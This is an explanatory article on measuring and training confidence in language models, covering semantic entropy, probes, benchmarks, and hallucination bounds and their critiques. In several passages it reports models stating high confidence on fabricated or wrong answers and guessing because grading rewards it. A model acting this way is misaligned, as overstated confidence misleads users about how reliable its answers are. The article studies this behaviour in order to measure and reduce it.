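Semantic entropy is a score for the question, not for a particular answer. It is 0.80 nats whether the user sees G12C or G12D, whereas the agreement score is 70% for the first and 20% for the second. Semantic entropy is also not a probability. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* that scores of this type can rank answers well but are not calibrated, and that they require a lot of computation because the model must be sampled repeatedly. They convert such a score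 into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers. For example, a score of 0.80 nats might correspond to a 65% chance of being right on a particular set of questions.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for the probability of "True", 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The probability of "True" already seemed to work better in the larger models tested.

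Errors in grouping sampled answers by meaning carry over into the uncertainty score. In one example, researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The grouping treated these as different meanings, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

Measuring semantic entropy takes more steps for longer texts. To check biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4, the researchers used software to split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim measured how consistent GPT-4 was about that claim. Each biography contained about seven claims, so checking it required at least 21 further answers.

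### Ten samples with the same mistake

Suppose a model's training text often gives the wrong year, 1954, for the first Pippi Longstocking book. The model may then write "1954" in all ten samples. Agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is 0, just as for a fact that the model always gets right. Drawing a hundred samples or grouping them better would not change these scores. The other scores have the same problem, since the year will have a high token probability and the model is likely to label its answer true.

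Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They state that the method is not meant to detect errors a model has learned from its training text.

A good AUROC can conceal wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, all with an entropy of 0. Of its 30 wrong answers, 20 vary from sample to sample and 10 are always the same. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (20 + 5)/30 = 0.83. But a system that shows only answers with zero entropy still shows 80, of which 10 are wrong, and the threshold can't be made any stricter.

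It is hard to tell from the study how common these errors are. Its evidence that confabulations are a main source of error is that semantic entropy outperformed the activation classifier, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error as well. This evidence is weak because the classifier may simply have been poor.

### Stated confidence

Researchers can elicit a stated confidence by prompting a model for a number along with its answer or straight after it. Confidence Bench, a benchmark of 200 questions by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, uses whole numbers from 0 to 100. Its prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

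The quality of the stated number depends heavily on the model. On questions with a single right answer, Goloburda and colleagues measured 0.86 for GPT-4.1 on their scale from 0 to 1, but only about 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Jenane and colleagues found that the uncertainty stated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, was almost useless on trivia and search questions, with an AUROC of 0.52 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42. These improved to 0.66 and 0.34 when the model first reasoned about its uncertainty.

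### Probes on internal activations

Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer processes further. A probe is a small separate program that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is right. To build one, a researcher

1. has the model answer several hundred questions with known answers,
2. stores the activations from one layer for each answer,
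3. marks each answer as right or wrong, and
4. fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates right answers from wrong ones.

For a linear probe, the confidence in a new answer is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. The calculation takes hardly any time, but only the developer of a closed model can carry it out, because outsiders don't have access to the activations.

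Subramani and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from six models. They evaluated confidence scores by the area under the EURO curve, which measures how useful a score is to someone deciding which answers to trust. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the area was 0.72 for raw token probabilities, 0.79 for the better of two recalibrated versions and 0.83 for the best classifier. On one-sentence summaries of scientific papers, the figures were 0.66, 0.77 and 0.78. Almost all of the gain on summaries therefore came from recalibration rather than from the activations.

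A probe can also learn a pattern that holds only for its training questions. The activation classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and used it on another. Semantic entropy needs no training, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put their 200 questions to 15 commercial models. They keep the questions private, so that no model can meet them in training. There are 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing. Each model answered all of them three times at a temperature of 1, and a model that refused to answer got a random option and a confidence of 25%. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

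The benchmark ranks participants by Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and always gave 25% as their confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table also shows the score each participant would have had by giving its own overall accuracy as its confidence every time, a comparison the benchmark doesn't make.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | ECE |
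|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The first three participants have almost the same Brier score, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well largely because it was right so often. The volunteer was right least often of the three, but had the lowest ECE and gained the most from varying the confidence between questions. The gap of 0.002 between the volunteer and the two models is too small to show that the models did better, because the models' scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012.

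The chance baseline is misleading for the same reason. A random guesser is wrong three times in four, so it can score well by always reporting 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than this guesser, but its confidence was still informative, since a constant 67% would have scored worse, at 0.220. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did fail, since it would have scored much better by reporting 55% every time. Nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

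GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. At high effort it was 0.121, which is too close to the standard score to rank the two. On the questions whose answers no model could know, the best models mostly stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, so something in the wording or the options may have given the answers away. The volunteer got only 28% of these questions right.

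The test used a single volunteer and 200 multiple-choice questions in English, which can't represent people in general or what they ask a chatbot. Because one of the four options is always right, a model could also get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. The newest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, are older than the Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 models in the AA-Omniscience rankings. Those rankings don't use stated confidence, so they can't show whether the test's results hold for the newer models.

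### A study in which confidence pointed the wrong way

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026, preprint) reports that models are most confident when they are making things up. Mason and Anand tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral), asking after an answer, "How confident are you in this answer?" The stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, which means that a right answer had higher confidence than a fabrication only about one time in three.

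Most of the difference from Confidence Bench probably comes from the models and the questions. The four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Jenane and colleagues also found stated confidence to be close to chance in a model of this size. Many of the questions invite fabrication by asking about invented syndromes, people, treaties and citations. Others ask about ordinary facts or true but odd ones, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. A model can detect from the wording that it cannot answer a question about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, but a plausible name for an invented syndrome gives no such clue. Once the model has described the syndrome's symptoms, it generates its confidence from text that includes that description.

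The prompts and measures also differ. The Confidence Bench prompt specifies what the model should say when it is guessing, while the question that Mason and Anand quote gives no scale. Unlike the AUROC, the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

The inversion may have another explanation. The preprint describes calculating AUROC by comparing answerable questions with unanswerable ones, and in its main experiment a refusal to answer an unanswerable question counts as correct. The models' overall accuracy in that experiment was 75.8% on equal numbers of both kinds, so they must have handled at least half of the unanswerable questions correctly. A model that replies "There was no such treaty" is right to say it is very confident. If Mason and Anand calculated the figure for stated confidence in the same way, replies like this would have lowered it. This can't be confirmed, because the preprint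 gives no full prompt, sample size or breakdown by model for that figure. The result is a good reason to distrust the stated confidence of small models on invented subjects, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is inverted in general.

Mason and Anand recommend a score based on token probabilities. At each token, they calculate the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The score had an AUROC of 0.757 for telling answerable from unanswerable questions. Having a person check the 30% of answers with the most suspicious scores would have raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%. Choosing which answers to check by length alone would have raised it to 87.6%, so most of the benefit was available without access to probabilities.

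Token entropy failed to identify invented citations. They had lower entropy than real ones because a model can write "Smith et al., 2024" fluently, but has to get specific details right to cite a real paper. The preprint reporting this result is also inconsistent about fabrications in general, describing them as high-entropy in one figure and low-entropy in another.

The preprint also contains a proof that a model which is given only the question can't be honest in all circumstances. Its example is a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded. If the study exists, the model should report the conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline. The question is the same in both cases, so the model must respond in the same way and will be wrong in one of them. But the proof assumes that the model would also be the same in both cases. If the study existed, papers citing it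 might have been in the training text, and the model would then be different. The proof also counts only near-certain answering and near-certain declining as honest, so it doesn't rule out a model that gives the conclusion with a calibrated confidence of 40%.

### What happens when the wording changes

A confidence score should stay the same if only the wording changes, and it should usually change if the meaning of the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether ten methods meet these requirements on 11 models. They paired each question with ten different instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence scores when the answers meant the same thing. They also sampled ten answers to the same prompt and compared scores both between answers that meant the same thing and between answers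 that didn't.

The table gives average results for five of the methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The first two columns show the typical spread of the confidences, as a standard deviation in percentage points. The last column shows how much more the confidences differed between two answers with different meanings than between two with the same meaning.

| Method | Reworded instruction | Reworded answer | Different answer |
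|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Probability of "True" | 7 | 6 | 25 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The scores stayed steady when Xia and colleagues reworded the prompt, but the rewordings were mild. The question never changed, and every instruction asked for a short answer. When Kim and Kang made a larger change to the prompt, the average token-probability score of the same answers rose almost fivefold.

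More seriously, stated confidence hardly changed when the answer did. Suppose a model states 60% confidence in each of the three birthdays it gave for Adam Kalai. At most one can be right, so the confidences should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 180%. A user who sees only one date can't notice this.

A confidence score can do well on ECE and AUROC even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that reflects exactly how hard each question is but ignores the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because easy questions get more right answers than hard ones. Semantic entropy, by design, also can't distinguish between right and wrong answers to the same question. The study left out sampling methods because its own tests rely on repeated samples.

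A small difference in confidence between two answers is not always a fault, because both should have low confidence if both are wrong. The measure also ignores which answer gets the higher confidence, so a method that gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones would score as well as a method that did the opposite.

The two probes differ mainly in where they read the activations. The first reads them at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so its score can't depend on the answer. It estimates whether the model is likely to answer correctly. The second reads them at the end of the answer. On PopQA, it had the highest AUROC of the ten methods, 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the first probe and 0.66 for stated confidence.

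## How training shapes a model's confidence

Training determines how informative a model's confidence is. Pretraining tends to calibrate the model's token probabilities, and later training stages often undo this calibration.

### Why predicting text leads to calibration

During pretraining, the model's penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The average penalty is the cross-entropy:

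$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i p_i \ln \hat{p}_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often token $i$ follows the context in real text, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's probability for it. Like the Brier score, this loss is a proper scoring rule, and only the true frequencies minimise it. Suppose 70% of texts continue "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Vimmerby" and 30% with "Sweden". A model that gives them 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61. The loss is 0.69 if the model splits them evenly and 0.93 if it gives them 95% and 5%.

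In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole statements. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down and the others up would lower its loss. Training should therefore produce this correction if the model is flexible enough to make it. The argument covers only one dividing line between likely and unlikely statements, so it does not guarantee a low expected calibration error (ECE).

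A model calibrated to text assigns probabilities that reflect how often words appear, not whether they are true. "Vimmerby" and "Sweden" are both correct answers to where Astrid Lindgren was born, but they share the probability between them. If 30% of texts wrongly dated the first Pippi Longstocking book to 1954, a calibrated model would give that year a 30% probability. This kind of calibration doesn't even guarantee coherent text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated token by token but mostly produce gibberish.

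Most of the early evidence on calibration comes from multiple-choice exams, where predicting the text is close to predicting the truth because the letter after "Answer:" is usually the right one. Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated and that its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. A 2025 preprint gives theoretical reasons to expect good calibration from base models, but it still uses the GPT-4 chart as its illustration. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions doesn't establish that a base model is calibrated about facts in free text.

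### Why a calibrated base model fabricates

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model can write falsehoods because it predicts text well. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Twenty famous people account for 800 of them, with 40 each, and 200 other people appear once each. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next such statement concerns somebody new at 20%, the share of statements about people who appear exactly once. This is because if one removes a statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't mention that person.

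A calibrated model has to match this frequency, so about 20% of the birthday statements it writes should be about people missing from its training text. For each of these people, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

The number of people who appear once, 200 in this case, indicates how many facts are missing from the training text. The model won't necessarily get those 200 people's birthdays wrong, and it may have memorised them all.

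Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{fabrication rate} \ge m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3r}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $m$ is the share of training statements that occur exactly once, $r$ is the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones, and $n$ is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is the gap between how likely the model is to generate statements and how often they occur in real text, measured after grouping statements that the model generates with similar probability.

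With a million documents, $m = 0.20$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a million falsehoods for every fact, the bound for a perfectly calibrated model is $0.20 - 0.0003 - 0.0062$, or about 19%. A miscalibration of 0.05 lowers it to about 14%.

With birthdays, $r$ is 1/364 and the third term alone is 0.82, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version for questions and answers that replaces this term with 2/364, or 0.005, and also covers training text that contains "I don't know". Its allowance for chance is larger, so it needs more data. With a billion examples, 20% of them one-offs, the bound is again about 19%.

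The result applies only to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala's example is who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of all posts about lunches occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Capitals appear many times, so the bound doesn't predict errors about them. It also gives little reason to expect invented references, because authors and publishers mention their publications in many places. Models have still invented many, and in their 2026 article Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases.

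"Calibrated language models must hallucinate" uses calibration to mean how often a model generates a statement, not the confidence it attaches to an answer, so the paper does not show that honest confidence conflicts with true answers. An assistant that answers "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday is badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, since real texts do contain such dates, but it fabricates nothing. If it gives 95% confidence to the answers it does offer and gets 95% of them right, that is all the calibration its readers need. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary system that answers only the questions in its database and those its calculator can solve. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

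### Tests of the bound and objections to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which predict each token from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. As that share increased, the fabrication rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The fabrication rate was only about half the share of one-off facts, but miscalibration also rose, so the results are compatible with the bound.

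The researchers then made models miscalibrated on purpose. In fine-tuning experiments with larger language models on short biographies, they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about what they had already seen. This cut fabrication by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, and this result is a reason to reconsider that practice. Repetition may help less when a user asks a question, such as an obscure person's birthday, because the model can't keep to familiar people as it can when it writes freely. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, and they were well placed to check it but not disinterested.

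The simplest bound assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in text. *Innovation* (2026) raises the theoretical objection that, without the assumption about frequency, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. In Kalai and Vempala's own weaker version, the third term grows in proportion to $n$. With a million falsehoods for every fact and $\delta = 0.01$, it passes 1 at about 3,300 documents, and real training sets are far larger. *Innovation* also derives lower bounds that complement theirs.

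The basic idea still holds despite this objection, since no model can work out an unrecorded birthday. But the bound doesn't give a fabrication rate for a commercial chatbot, because nobody outside the developer can count the facts that appear only once in its training data, and post-training has changed its calibration.

### Exams that reward guessing

Even if post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", models still make confident errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade them. When a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

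"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they may pass over a model that declines to answer when it should. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

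In an experiment in the 2026 article, four leading models of late 2025 each answered SimpleQA questions twice and then judged whether their two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the first one stood. Otherwise, the model declined to answer. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers with and without this check, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
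|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check raises all four models' scores when a wrong answer loses one point, and Grok's rises from 2 to 21. Someone who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state the penalty in each question, so that models can apply the threshold rule for when to answer. Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok's from 2 to 22 without the check. But the models remained overconfident. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

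The article also reports that the check improves accuracy when the model is told in the question that errors carry no penalty. In that condition, when its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of declining, so the gain came from a second attempt and doesn't show that declining has no downside.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, which makes ordinary questions more realistic tests. A model could also learn to be cautious only when it sees a scoring rule, and keep guessing otherwise. The experiment shows which methods a benchmark favours, but not whether changing benchmarks would lead developers to produce more honest models. Testing that would require training models under both kinds of grading.

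The argument is also better at explaining why models answer than why they sound sure. If the grader accepts "3 July, but that's a guess", it earns the same point as "3 July" alone. Right-or-wrong grading therefore gives a model no incentive to express low confidence and at most a weak one to express high confidence.

### What preference training adds

Training on human preferences may teach a model to sound certain. In this training, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. A rater who can't check a fact may prefer the reply that sounds more certain. If so, the reward model learns to favour certainty, and the assistant learns to express it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found reward models that favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer.

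Reinforcement learning can also distort token probabilities when the raters are unbiased. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%. If it picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it earns the reward 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always picks A, it earns the reward 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of "A" towards 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. This may have contributed to GPT-4's loss of calibration, but a chart of one model before and after reinforcement learning can't separate this effect from that of the raters' preferences.

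Released models tend to state high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models mathematics questions, ten times each. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when their answers were wrong. These models had been through several stages of post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage was responsible.

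### Paying for honest confidence

If rewards can make a model overconfident, a different reward might make it more honest. Damani and colleagues proposed one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and its reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term pays for being right, and the second is a Brier penalty. With a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% earns 0.49 on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.40. An ordinary correctness reward would pay both of them 0.70.

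Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With the combined reward, the best it can expect from an answer with a probability $p$ of being right is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This grows with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Whether an answer is right is a coarse signal, since a lucky guess counts the same as a well-founded answer. Jenane and colleagues therefore derived a probability of error from the spread of sampled answers and, in training, gave the model more reward the closer its stated uncertainty came to that probability.

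The reward used the absolute difference between the model's estimate and a target probability, so the model does best by matching the target. If the target were only 0 or 1, this reward would teach the model to exaggerate. Accuracy stays the same because the answers were fixed in advance and the training changed only a small add-on to the network, which operators can switch on after the answer is complete. The trained model produces its estimate without repeated sampling, but it may inherit sampling methods' high confidence in mistakes that the model always makes.

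Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.07 on trivia and search questions like those used in training. The untrained model's ECE was 0.34 when it reasoned about its uncertainty first. A version trained with only the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.16. The two trained versions ranked their answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83.

### Confidence levels that training never tries

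Wang and colleagues found a weakness in rewards of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it produces. If it nearly always states 90% confidence, it rarely learns that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

They express this with a formula for how strongly training adjusts the model's tendency to state a particular confidence:

$$\text{adjustment}_i = \pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

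Here $\pi_i$ is how often the model states value $i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $\bar{u}$ is the average reward over all the values the model states, weighted by how often it states them. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 40% of the time. The Brier penalty then averages 0.49 when the model states 90% and 0.24 when it states 40%. If the model states 40% half the time and 90% the rest, the push towards 40% is 0.0625. If it states 40% only 2% of the time, the push is about 0.005, less than a tenth as strong, even though the difference in penalty between the two values is still 0.25.

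When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, the model's ECE fell, but it used only a few confidence values and its AUROC did not improve during training. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues infer that the model only shifted its confidence among a few values and did not learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their test results don't fully support this, because the trained model's AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

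Their remedy is to show the model a wider range of confidences before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for the right responses and 20% for the wrong ones, and the average target equals the success rate of 40%. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns its confidence from all the responses but its reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

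### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested each version on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly general knowledge and reading. The table gives the averages.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
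| Model as released | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| The same, after the confidence lessons | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Training with a reward for correctness alone hardly changed the model's overconfidence on mathematics. Adding the Brier penalty more than halved the overconfidence, with no loss of accuracy. This is better evidence that incentives matter than the survey of benchmarks, because the experiment changed the reward and measured the effect on the model.

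On the other questions, the gains were smaller. After training with the Brier penalty, the model's stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 31 percentage points, and its Brier score was 0.311. Stating 44% confidence on every question would have scored 0.246. When the confidence lessons came first, the score improved to 0.232, slightly better than any constant confidence could achieve. C3RL, another of the five confidence rewards in the study, did worse than the released model on these questions in both ECE and AUROC. With the lessons first, its ECE fell to 0.17, but its AUROC of 0.63 was still below the released model's.

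Jenane and colleagues tested the opposite direction, training on trivia and testing on school mathematics. The Brier-trained model's ECE on mathematics was 0.33, about the same as the untrained model's 0.32 and worse than the 0.22 the untrained model reached when it reasoned first. Its AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.67, so it ranked its answers better even though its confidence levels were no more accurate. The model trained on the sampling-based target had a similar AUROC but an ECE of only 0.03. This is the most encouraging result on an unfamiliar subject, but it comes from one small model and one set of problems.

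Overconfidence therefore comes partly from what training rewards, and developers can reduce it. The extent of the improvement depends on the questions they train on. A user who asks about a subject those questions didn't cover may get a confidence figure that is no better calibrated than before, with nothing in the reply to indicate the gap in training.

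## Whether stated confidence tracks the basis of the answer

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but a number can match accuracy and still have little to do with why the model gave a particular answer. Somebody who reads "90% sure" might credit the model with any of the following:

- Correctness: the model states higher confidence when its answer is right than when it is wrong.
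- Evaluation: the number comes from a process that evaluates the answer.
- Basis: the number depends on the quality of whatever produced the answer, and falls if that support disappears.

The correctness claim can be true when the basis claim is false. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about where people were born, and its software places an encyclopedia page about each person in the context. Fifty of the people are famous, and the model gets 45 of them right. The other fifty are obscure and their pages are patchy, so it gets only 20 right. The model bases its confidence only on the name, stating 90% for famous people and 40% for obscure ones. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.77.

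One day the pages fail to load. The model now relies on memory and guesswork, and gets 30 of the famous people and 5 of the obscure ones right. It still states 90% confidence for the famous people and 40% for the obscure ones, because the names are the same. Its AUROC is still 0.77, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. But both confidence figures are 30 percentage points too high, and the replies don't show that the model has lost its source.

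The evaluation claim can also be true without the basis claim. A process might compare "Perfect Guard Group Buy" with the initials PGGB, find that all four letters match, and raise the confidence, even though any invented name with those initials would pass the same check.

### Whether there is a degree of belief to report

Philosophers call a degree of belief, such as being 60% sure of something, a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models*, ask whether a model that says it is 60% sure has a credence at all. They hold that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, as a factual claim that could be false. They find it plausible that models have credences, but think the evidence is inconclusive. They also raise the sceptical possibility that, even if models have credences, researchers' methods for measuring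 them do not track them, in which case the published attributions would generally be false.

Experiments on wording give this worry some support. In Kim and Kang's experiments, models gave the same answers very different token-probability scores depending on the preceding text, and it is hard to see how all those scores could measure one settled credence. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changes between incompatible answers, so the figures can add up to more than 100%. Such credences are incoherent, although people's credences are often incoherent too.

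The three claims about stated confidence can be tested without settling this debate, because stated confidence could track the basis of an answer even if the model has no beliefs, just as a fuel gauge tracks the fuel in a tank.

### When the number forms

A model could work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it could assess its answer as it finishes writing it and use that assessment later. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on trivia questions with the open model Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the line break right after the answer. The computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so at the line break the model has no information that a request for a confidence rating will follow. If the activations there affect the rating, the model has formed an assessment without being asked.

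They intervened in several ways:

- Steering: they took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it at the line break. The stated confidence rose, and it fell when they reversed the direction. The same change one token later had no effect.
- Patching: they overwrote the answer's activations with averages from other questions, and the stated confidence dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back.
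- Swapping: they moved the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not produce this shift.
- Blocking: with a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they prevented the position that produces the digit from drawing directly on the question and answer. About 10% of the digits changed, no more than in a control condition. When they cut that position off from the line break instead, about 21% changed.

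These results are good evidence that Gemma assesses its answer just after giving it, stores that assessment and uses it when asked for a rating. Most of the effects were partial, and with a longer prompt, cutting off the line break made no difference. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that in that case the information travelled through the many tokens in between. They describe the stored assessment as the main route, but not the only one. They also found that the line break plays a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

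The stored assessment also contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

Even with the extra information, however, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. None of the interventions changed the basis of the answer. Overwriting the answer's activations removes the answer itself, whereas a model whose encyclopedia page has failed to load still has an answer to evaluate.

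### Being right and being ready to answer

If the stored assessment contains more than token probabilities but is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, the additional information must concern something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The experimental design comes from studies in which a rat chooses between two ports, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that a choice will follow. In a separate step, it sees its answer again and either commits to sending it to a fictitious user or replaces it with "I don't know".

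Kumaran tested four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For telling right answers from wrong ones, calibrated token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Verbal categories, such as "Almost certain", had 0.53 to 0.65. Kumaran then measured how much better each score predicted the later decision than it predicted the truth:

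$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The median gap was 0.13 for the verbal categories and 0.02 for the token probabilities.

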